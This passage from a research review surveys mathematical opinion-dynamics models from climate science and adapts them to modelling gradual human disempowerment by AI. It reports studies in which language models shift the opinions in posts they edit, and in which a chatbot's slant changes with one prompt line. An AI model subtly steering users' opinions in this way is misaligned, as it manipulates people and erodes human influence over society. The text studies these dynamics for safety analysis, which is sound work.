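The baseline against which people judge change also matters. *Determinants of successful mitigation in coupled social-climate dynamics* (Shu and Fu, 2023) uses the replicator equation to drive a model of forest dieback. People in the model respond only to the change in temperature over the past ten years, so they have little reason to mitigate when the climate is hot but stable. In some runs, the share of mitigators was still swinging between almost 0 and almost 1 after 200 years. Moore and colleagues include a similar effect, in which people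 compare the weather with that of the past eight years. Gradual disempowerment could escape notice in the same way if people judge AI's influence against what it was a few years ago.

*Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) added to a coupled social–climate model a release of carbon that starts around a critical temperature, as forests burn and oceans absorb less. The climate did not tip if social learning was fast enough. In the worst cases, it tipped around 2060 with a critical temperature of 2°C and around 2120 with one of 3°C. The cost of mitigation and the strength of norms had little effect on tipping. But when norms were strong and mitigation was cheap enough, the sudden warming could push the population from almost no mitigation to full mitigation.

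All these models replace individuals with equations for groups or averages. *Earth system modeling with endogenous and dynamic human societies* (Donges, Heitzig and colleagues, 2019) describes a software framework, copan:CORE, that can keep the individuals. It lets modellers combine people, governments and changing social networks with equations for the economy and the carbon cycle. In the paper's deliberately simple example, people learn environmental awareness from one another and vote on climate policy. Because the framework is modular, a modeller could in principle run the same economy with agents and then with a reduced equation.

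### Two opinion categories against one hundred

*When Simple is Enough* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) tests whether a coupled model needs a fine-grained opinion scale. It combines two social models with two environmental models and runs each of the four pairs both with two opinion categories and with a full spectrum of opinion.

The first social model is the replicator equation with N categories, evenly spaced from −1 (no support for mitigation or conservation) to 1 (full support). The share $x_i$ in category i changes at the rate

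$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \kappa\,x_i\,(U_i - \bar U),$$

where $U_i$ is the category's payoff and $\bar U$ is the average payoff. The comparison is between N = 2 and N = 100. The second is a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model in which people differ in their susceptibility to influence. Its binary version still simulates everyone on the full scale, and only rounds each opinion to −1 or 1 before averaging. It therefore tests a coarser output, while the replicator comparison tests a smaller model.

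One environmental model describes carbon and temperature. The other describes land that can be forest or grassland, where fire holds back new trees when forest is sparse. In both, opinions affect the environment only through their mean. The carbon model multiplies emissions by (1 − m)/2, where m is the mean opinion.

The error measure adds up the gap between the two versions over time and divides it by the size of a reference curve, usually one of the two:

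$$\text{error} = \frac{\int |f_{\text{binary}}(t) - f_{\text{spectrum}}(t)|\,dt}{\int |f_{\text{ref}}(t)|\,dt}.$$

Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues calculated the error for mean opinion and for temperature or forest cover. They varied one parameter at a time, for example the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.10 and mean susceptibility from 0.2 to 0.8. They repeated each sweep under a second condition, such as a critical temperature of 3°C instead of 2°C. For the Friedkin–Johnsen model, they averaged the errors over repeated runs with different random susceptibilities.

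| Pair | What they varied | Typical error | Where it was larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator and climate | learning rate, reluctance, conformity, perceived climate cost | below 15% | a few settings |
| Friedkin–Johnsen and climate | susceptibility, response to warming, speed of adjustment, range of influence | below 10% | highest susceptibility |
| Replicator and forest | learning rate, response to forest cover, forest growth and loss | below 10% | weak response to forest cover, strong effect of opinion on forest |
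| Friedkin–Johnsen and forest | the four social parameters above, forest growth and loss | very small for forest cover, larger for opinion | very slow forest loss |

They recommend the binary version as a practical substitute when susceptibility is moderate and the ecosystem turns over at an appreciable rate. They recommend the full spectrum when susceptibility is high, turnover is very slow, or conditions are near a tipping point.

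### How far the result reaches

The replicator equation shows why the two versions can differ early on and still get a low error. In the forest model, payoffs are proportional to opinion, so multiplying each category's equation by its opinion and adding them up gives

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \kappa\,r_0\,(2F-1)\,V,$$

where F is forest cover, $r_0$ is the strength of people's response to it, and V is the variance of opinions. An even split between two categories has a variance of 1. An even spread over 100 categories has a variance of 0.34, so the mean initially moves only a third as fast. Both populations head for the same end of the scale, however, and the error averages the early gap over a run that continues until the forest settles. A modeller who cares about the first ten years after AI starts to influence opinion cannot count on errors below 15%.

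Averaging over time can also hide late differences. Suppose temperature in the reference run averages 2°C above its starting point between 2017 and 2200. If the other version is identical until 2170 and then 1°C warmer, the error is only 8%.

Rounding should also work badly for a population of moderates. If everyone's opinion were 0.2, the spectrum version would cut emissions by 60% and the binary version by 100%. The small errors in the Friedkin–Johnsen runs therefore suggest that most opinions were near the ends of the scale, or that the errors from rounding up and rounding down largely cancelled out.

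The test's biggest limit is that both versions affect the environment only through mean opinion. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not assess differences in variance or extreme outcomes. Neither social model has a contact network, and the only randomness is in the susceptibilities, which stay fixed during a run. The test is good evidence that a coupled model can use coarse opinion categories if its other equations respond to mean opinion. It does not test the effects of networks and chance, which caused many of the largest errors when researchers compared equations with agent-based simulations.

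### A committed minority and the timing of change

The share of people who will never change their minds can matter more than the average opinion. *Tipping to Climate Action* (Wyse, Foxall and Tyson, 2025) models a committed minority who always argue for climate action. Everyone else remembers the last 25 opinions they heard and repeats the more common one. If the minority exceeds about 31% of the population, everyone else comes to support action; below that, inaction can persist.

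The minority starts at 10%. Each extreme weather event temporarily adds 1.4 percentage points, and such events become 10% more frequent with each degree of warming. Several events in quick succession can therefore push the minority over the threshold. Wyse and colleagues assume that opinion changes much faster than the climate, so they replace the agents with their steady state at every step. Emissions then follow

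$$E = r\,E_{\text{best}} + (1-r)\,E_{\text{worst}},$$

where r is the share of statements that favour action, and the best and worst cases are standard emissions scenarios.

About 40% of 10,000 runs crossed the threshold. This share doesn't measure how likely such a change is, because Wyse and colleagues chose the parameters to make it happen in roughly half the runs. The results on timing are more useful. The earlier the public changed its mind, the cooler the world was in 2100, and the coolest run crossed the threshold around 2030. Most runs that crossed it did so too late to end up much cooler than those that never did, which had a median warming of 4.9°C. A disempowerment model should likewise report when public opinion turns against AI's growing role, since a late turn may not restore much human influence.

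The steady-state assumption makes these turns unrealistically abrupt. In one run that tipped around 2090, emissions fell from about 100 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year to below zero within a single one-day time step. Opinion might shift quickly, but replacing power stations and changing laws takes longer. If the culture variable in a coupled model can jump, the model needs a slower variable between opinion and its effects, like the carbon price in Moore and colleagues' model.

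The change is also permanent, because no committed minority argues for inaction. Wyse and colleagues think adding one might make the change reversible. A model of disempowerment could need two such groups, one that always supports a larger role for AI and one that never does.

### What a disempowerment model can borrow

The interface between the social and climate models is the easiest part to reuse. The social equation takes temperature as input and outputs a share of people, so a modeller can replace either model without rewriting the other. For disempowerment, the input might be AI's economic share K, and the output might be public support for limits on AI. The output should probably pass through a policy variable with its own inertia.

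Researchers also activate these models in stages. Bury and colleagues ran the climate model from 1800 to 2014 on recorded emissions, with the social part fixed, and then let opinion evolve. In the forest models, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues let the forest settle first. Staging makes it easier to see which part of a model causes an odd result, but starting the social equation in 2014 means that the historical run doesn't test it.

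Moore and colleagues tried to test their model against opinion surveys and carbon prices from nine rich countries between 2013 and 2020. The data suggested that people mostly associate with others who agree with them and rarely change groups, but provided much less information about how policy responds to opinion. Data on AI cover a similarly short period, so a modeller should expect to learn little from them about that response.

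Wide parameter sweeps are useful because much remains uncertain. In the 2025 tipping-point model, the extra warming from tipping was largest at an intermediate learning rate, so comparing only a slow and a fast rate could have missed the peak. Bury and colleagues varied two parameters together and found that the most efficient way to reduce warming was to speed up social learning and then cut the cost of mitigation.

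The equations need to vary as well. Beckage and colleagues tried three curves for how people respond to extreme events. One gave warming between 3.6 and 5.2°C, and another gave the full range from 3.4 to 6.2°C. In *The Earth has humans, so why don't our climate models?*, Beckage and Lacasse recommend using several theories of human behaviour side by side, as climate scientists already do with physical models. A disempowerment model could do the same with the running model, the tanh rule and the replicator equation.

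### What does not carry over

Climate modellers join an uncertain social equation to well-tested physics. Temperature is measured in degrees and carbon in tonnes, and laboratory measurements supply constants such as the one that relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. Even the two-equation climate model that Wyse and colleagues use comes within about 0.5°C of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's projections for 2100 in most scenarios. When a coupled run gives a strange result, modellers can therefore start by checking the social part.

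A disempowerment model has no well-tested equations to rely on. Economists measure output and wages, but nobody has a tested equation for how AI's economic share responds to public support, or an agreed unit for political influence. The economic and political equations could be as wrong as the cultural one, and errors in one could hide errors in another. How outside events affect opinion is uncertain in climate models too. Wyse and colleagues note that nobody knows the form of the relationship between extreme events and climate action.

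These models also lack a dominant source. The nearest equivalent is the climate-denying rumours in *Climate-denying rumor propagation in a coupled socio-climate model* (Kumar, Bauch and Anand, 2025). Adding the running model's term s(1 − x) to the replicator equation would supply a source, but its strength s would be another unmeasured parameter.

The feedback in a disempowerment model may have the opposite sign. In the climate models, warming gives people a reason to reduce emissions, which limits further warming, so faster social learning usually helps. Suppose instead that x is the share of people who rely on AI for decisions, and that a perceived benefit that grows with K replaces f(T). If reliance also raises K, x and K reinforce each other. Faster social learning would then speed up the loss of human influence, at least until people noticed the harm and began to copy those who relied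 on AI less.

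## Connecting the culture variable to economic and political equations

A coupled model needs functions that turn economic and political conditions into pressure on opinion, and others that turn opinion into actions such as voting and buying. The slopes of these functions, together with the rule by which people change their minds, determine whether a small rise in AI's economic share K dies away or grows.

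### Inputs to culture

A modeller can derive the strength of the source, s, from AI's share of what people read. Suppose people come across an opinion at rate c and adopt it. A share p of this material comes from AI, and a share q of the AI material favours the source's position. Copying between people cancels as before, which leaves

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a(1-2x) + cp\,(q-x).$$

If all AI material favours the position (q = 1), this is the running model with s = cp. With c = 1 and a = 0.05 per month, AI has to supply only 10% of the material to bring alignment to 75%.

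Regulation can act on p or on q. In this example, halving the amount of AI material lowers alignment to 67%, while requiring 40% of the material to oppose the position lowers it to 55%. Statistics on how much content AI produces are therefore of limited use without a measure of its slant.

Spending on persuasion can raise both p and q, probably with diminishing returns, because people have limited time to read. If p is proportional to E/(E + E₀), where E is spending and E₀ a constant, doubling E raises p by a third when E = E₀ but by only 5% when E = 10E₀.

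The policy framework in *Memetic Capture* includes an index that could supply some of these inputs. The index includes the share of widely consumed works created mainly by people and the share of curation decisions made by people. It adds these to measures of human interaction and diversity, so a rise in diversity could hide a fall in human production. A coupled model should therefore use the components separately.

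### Outputs from culture

| Output | Aggregate it needs |
|---|---|
| Votes | private alignment x in each constituency |
| Compliance | the share of people who visibly comply |
| Demand for human or AI services | alignment weighted by spending |
| Capacity to organize | the number of opponents and how often they meet one another |

Votes depend on private alignment because ballots are secret, and on its value in each constituency because majority rule is nonlinear.

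Compliance depends on what people see others do. *The propensity for disobedience* (2026) models the share of people who break a rule. Full compliance and universal rule-breaking can both be stable under the same incentives with one form of social feedback, while the share changes continuously with negative feedback. Two countries with the same value of x could therefore differ completely in how much people obey decisions made by AI, so compliance needs its own variable.

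Each person's preferences affect demand in proportion to how much they spend. Suppose 60% of a population prefer AI services, but 90% of the richest fifth do, and that fifth does half the spending. Weighted by spending, the preference for AI is 71%. If the owners of AI companies gain a larger share of income, this figure can rise even if nobody's preferences change.

Opponents of the source have to find one another to organize. The share of an opponent's contacts who are also opponents is 1 − ρ/[2(1 − x)], where ρ is the density of active links. If x = 0.8 and people mix at random, ρ is 0.32 and an opponent with ten contacts has two fellow opponents among them. If ρ is 0.08 at the same x, that opponent has eight. Opponents can organize more easily in the second case, although they may find it harder to persuade anyone else.

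### Fixed, filtering and retrained sources

So far the source has been a separate sender with a fixed view. AI systems also rewrite and summarise what people say to one another. Suppose an AI system changes a share θ of the messages that oppose its position into messages that support it. People without the position then adopt it at rate a + c[x + θ(1 − x)], and people with it abandon it at rate a + c(1 − θ)(1 − x). The average follows

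$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a(1-2x) + c\,\theta\,(1-x),$$

so the filter has the same average effect as a source with s = cθ. The two differ if people start talking to one another twice as often. The filter's effect then doubles, while a separate source has the same effect as before because it sends no more messages.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, analysed such a filter in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with opinions from 0 to 1 and a weight of λ on each person's private view. The filter moves every message a fraction θ of the way to a fixed point ν, so it acts as an "invisible neighbor" of every user. If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the ratio of the final shift in average opinion to the shift from filtering everyone's private view once is

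$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)\theta}.$$

With λ = 0.3, θ = 0.1, ν = 1 and an average private view of 0.5, one pass through the filter raises the average opinion by 0.05, but it eventually settles 0.095 above the average private view. This happens because people pass on opinions that the filter has already shifted, and the filter shifts them again. In simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used AI to edit their posts, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the shift from a single pass.

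To see whether real systems behave like this, Tsirtsis and colleagues prompted nine language models to improve or draft posts while preserving their meaning. Gemma 3 12B shifted Twitter posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Across models and topics, the opinion a model gave when asked directly correlated only moderately with the direction of its edits (r = 0.41). Modellers should therefore estimate θ and ν from a language model's edits rather than its stated opinions.

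Tsirtsis and colleagues also reproduced a feature of the platform X in which the chatbot Grok explains posts. Its explanations supported pro-life posts on abortion more often than pro-choice ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they removed one of the prompt's four guidelines, an instruction to give "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives. A platform can thus change the source's slant by editing one sentence of the prompt. They doubt that European law would prevent this, because a biased edit is legal and probably doesn't count as a systemic risk.

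A third kind of source learns from the people it influences. Let y be the share of the source's messages that favour the position, and suppose retraining moves y towards x at rate r:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a(1-2x)+s(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=r(x-y).$$

Alignment now settles at 50% however large s is, but it recovers more slowly from disturbances because the system keeps repeating what people used to think. With a = 0.05 and s = r = 0.1 per month, a deviation eventually shrinks at 0.038 per month, compared with 0.1 without the source.

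This changes if developers add a slant. If they give weight 0.1 to a fixed position at 1 and the rest to users' opinions, the effective strength of the source is 0.1s. Alignment is then 55% for s = 0.1 but 75% for s = 1, so the same small slant has a much larger effect once people rely heavily on the system.

### Loop gain and the opinion rule

Let X(K) be the alignment that opinion settles at for a given K, and h(x) the share of the economy that AI would reach if alignment stayed at x. If K rises by a small amount, alignment changes by X′(K) times that amount, which then changes AI's share by a further factor of h′(x). The loop gain is the product

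$$G = X'(K)\,h'(x).$$

If each variable is stable when the other is held fixed, their joint equilibrium is stable when the gain G is below 1 and unstable when it is above 1, however fast either variable moves. If opinion moves much faster than the economy, the economy returns to equilibrium at a rate proportional to 1 − G, so recovery takes ten times as long at G = 0.9 as at G = 0.

In the running model with a = 0.1 and s = 0.4K per year, the equilibrium is X(K) = (1 + 4K)/(2 + 4K). Its slope, 4/(2 + 4K)², falls from 1 at K = 0 to 0.11 at K = 1, because fewer people remain to be persuaded. If AI's share responds linearly to alignment, with h(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x, the only equilibrium is x = 78% and K = 64%, with a gain of 0.10. Other rising straight lines also give one equilibrium, provided h(0.5) is above zero, because h(X(K)) is then a concave curve that starts above the diagonal and can cross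 it only once.

The tanh rule can give a different result with the same economic response. Differentiating its equilibrium condition gives

$$\frac{dm}{db}=\frac{\beta(1-m^2)}{1-\beta(1-m^2)},$$

which is β/(1 − β) for an evenly split population without bias. This grows without bound as conformity β approaches 1. Suppose the bias is b = 0.4(K − 0.5), so that people lean against the source when K is below one half and towards it when K is above. Since h(x) = 0.5 + 0.25m, b equals 0.1m when the economy is in equilibrium, and the gain at an even split is 0.1β/(1 − β).

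| β | dm/db at an even split | Loop gain | Stable values of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1.9 | 32% or 68% |
| 2 | even split already unstable | – | 1% or 99% |

A joint equilibrium satisfies m = tanh(1.1βm), so the economy has the same effect as a 10% increase in conformity. Two stable states appear once β exceeds 0.91. At β = 0.95, the opinion model alone has one equilibrium for each fixed K, and the economic model alone has one for each fixed x, but the coupled model has two stable states and can tip from one to the other.

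The running model still has a single equilibrium if AI material takes both sides, with q = K. The slope of X(K) is then cp/(2a + cp), which is always below 1, and the economic response halves it. The single equilibrium therefore doesn't depend on the source pushing only one way, which is how it differs from the bias in the comparison.

Tipping can also come from the economic side. Suppose a law holds AI's share at 25% until alignment exceeds 70%, after which the share rises to 75%. Under the running model with s = 0.4K, alignment settles at 67% when the share is 25% and at 80% when it is 75%, so both states persist. The opinion rule determines whether the coupled model tips, but only when the other responses are smooth.

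Opinion also adjusts slowly near β = 1, as it does near any tipping point. If people reconsider once a month, an evenly split population has a relaxation time of 20 months at β = 0.95, so a modeller can no longer assume that opinion keeps up with the economy.

In *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (Ma, Sudakow and colleagues, 2025), the population's average opinion changes how strongly agents influence one another. Making individual choices more random can then create two stable states, whereas under the ordinary rule it removes them. If AI makes people more or less inclined to follow the majority, K should enter the equation through β as well as b.

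With more variables, a single product is no longer enough. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) couples public trust in government AI to controversies about it. Each agent's trust follows the Friedkin–Johnsen model plus a response to controversy, and controversy depends on past trust and past controversy. The system recovers from a shock if every eigenvalue of the matrix that carries deviations from one step to the next has magnitude below 1.

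For identical agents, and when the two effects reinforce each other, this again reduces to a loop gain:

$$G=\frac{j}{(1-w)(1-e)} < 1.$$

Here w is the weight people give to others' trust, e is the share of controversy that carries over to the next step, and j is the product of the effects of trust on controversy and of controversy on trust. With w = 0.5, raising e from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the largest safe value of j from 0.1 to 0.05. Lai and colleagues stress that a high-trust society can be fragile and a low-trust one stable. This follows in their model because it is linear, so its gain cannot depend on the level of trust. Under the tanh rule, the gain does depend on the level of opinion.

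### What published equations assume about culture

Most equations for human dependence on AI describe skills, and the assumed law of learning largely determines whether they predict collapse. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) shows this clearly. Its positive steady states for adaptive capacity z satisfy

$$z^{\gamma-1}(1-z)=\frac{\rho(1-\sigma)}{\eta\,\sigma},$$

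where σ is how much people explore for themselves, η and ρ are the rates of learning and loss, and γ sets how strongly learning depends on existing capacity. Take ρ/η = 0.25. If γ = 1, capacity is 75% at σ = 0.5 and declines smoothly to zero at σ = 0.2. If γ = 2, capacity is 50% at σ = 0.5 and collapses with any further fall in exploration. The exponent has much the same role as α in the nonlinear voter model, and it needs the same kind of measurement.

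In the model by Sahoo, human capacity C shrinks each year by a factor that depends on delegation D:

$$C_{t+1}=C_t\,\big(1-\delta D_t-\alpha\,[\text{capacity unused}]\big).$$

Sahoo describes one outcome in which people with high initial capacity limit delegation and another in which they lose control. But nothing in this equation can raise capacity, C. With δ = 0.08, delegating 10% of decisions halves capacity in about 86 years, even if people use the capacity they have. This irreversibility is an assumption of the model, and adding a term for training or recruitment could remove it.

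*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* reports a critical level of reliance on AI beyond which the system degenerates. But for a fixed level of reliance, its equations are linear and have exactly one equilibrium, which is stable at every positive level. The threshold in its simulation is only the point where equilibrium data quality changes fastest. The equation for human cognition also contains neither data quality nor AI capability, so the model has no feedback from either to people. The paper interprets one state as "low-diversity", but diversity isn't a variable in the model.

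Imitation does appear in Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. Human capability H falls as people delegate more, and the share of tasks they delegate, D, follows

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\gamma(M-H)D(1-D)+\delta D^2(1-D),$$

where M is AI capability relative to human experts, from 0 to 1. The last term is social pressure. It comes from a mean-field closure in which everyone responds to average delegation, and it can only increase delegation.

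Suppose people instead follow the majority in either direction, as in the climate models, so the last term becomes δD(1 − D)(2D − 1). A society with full capability and almost no delegation would then stay stable until M reached 1 + δ/γ, which is above the top of the scale. The prediction that capable AI eliminates the independent state therefore depends on a cultural assumption that Park and colleagues did not test. They fitted the capability equation to school test scores from 15 countries, but used internet adoption in place of the delegation equation.

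Park and colleagues also ran a version with 100 agents. In the equations, the independent state stays stable up to M = 1, but the agents' capability fell from 0.59 at about M = 0.85 to 0.16 at M = 0.90. Park and colleagues attribute this to random changes that push agents into dependence early. Elsewhere they call the equations a worst case, because the equations predict 46–152% more loss of capability than the agent version shows. The early collapse contradicts that for a society that starts out independent. The agent version also includes AI failures and generational turnover, so the gap between the two versions doesn't measure the closure error alone. Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not the threshold.

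Two other models start from agents. One of them, *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026), simulates how AI affects cultural evolution. It assumes a single AI system with a fixed influence on social learning, but states that real influence is probably more dynamic. A fixed influence cannot form a feedback loop with the economy, because economic changes cannot alter it.

Jochim and Bornholdt (2026), in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, connect opinion to political upheaval. In their model, 2,500 agents on a grid copy their neighbours' opinions, more readily when an opinion is already popular, but never return to one they have held before. New opinions appear slowly. One opinion dominates for a long time, then fragments and quickly gives way to another. The effective number of opinion groups rises well before each takeover. In the simulations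 by Qiu and colleagues, diversity instead fell as the system approached lock-in, so a warning sign found under one opinion rule can move in the opposite direction under another.

Their model also shows why the output matters. In a well-mixed population, a new opinion with share C spreads in proportion to C²(1 − C). On the grid, the number of opinion changes depends on the length of the borders between groups and falls roughly linearly after its peak. Jochim and Bornholdt compared this decline with records of political violence, where the decline after peaks was also close to linear in China but fitted an exponential curve better in the United States. Violence is an uncertain proxy for opinion change, since regimes can change peacefully and survive violent revolts. The model has no AI source or economy, and its memory rule excludes permanent lock-in because people who leave the source's position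 can never return to it.

No published model of disempowerment appears to derive its culture variable from an opinion model. Lai and colleagues come closest to a full coupling. Their model includes individual opinions and feedback in both directions, but it has no economy and addresses trust rather than human influence. Tsirtsis and colleagues derive the effect of AI on average opinion but do not let opinion affect AI. Park and colleagues compare an equation-based model with an agent-based one, but they model delegation rather than belief.

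The claim in *Memetic Capture* that culture is the entry point also lacks such support. The paper describes a loop in which culture affects politics, politics affects economic regulation, and regulation affects culture through AI adoption. The loop's gain is the product of the slopes of these links, so it is the same wherever one starts. The first disturbance could still enter through culture if AI affects opinion directly before it affects wages or laws. To show this, researchers would have to compare the size and timing of those effects.

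### Resistance and the missing negative feedback

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that reinforces the risk. People interpret what is happening, organize against it and sometimes resist because they feel their freedom is threatened (reactance). Groups that depend on AI may organize to defend it, and countries with different institutions will respond differently. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the case where people's expectations of powerful AI redirect its development before it arrives.

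These mechanisms can be written as equations. Reactance gives K a second, negative effect on the bias b. With mobilisation, the capacity to organise slows the growth of K. Because institutions differ, each country needs its own function h. If people react to the AI they expect, the opinion equation should include a forecast of K, much as one climate model has people respond to projected temperature.

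Negative effects reduce the loop gain. In the example with β = 0.95, reactance that cancels half the source's effect on the bias lowers the gain from 1.9 to 0.95. The two stable states disappear, although most of the model is unchanged. This supports Jedlička's view that leaving out resistance can change the kind of future a scenario predicts.

The historical evidence for strong resistance is weaker. Jedlička cites the Luddites and the Swing Riots, in which English workers broke machines, but concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička also acknowledges that the critique does not turn its mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios, so it does not estimate their strength.

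Jedlička writes that Kulveit and colleagues assume AI-enhanced security forces would prevent a revolution. A model can represent this by letting resistance weaken as K grows. If reactance cancels only a quarter of the source's effect instead of half, the gain in the example rises to 1.4 and the two stable states return. The disagreement is then partly about timing, since resistance that would stabilise a society when K is low may come too late once K is high.
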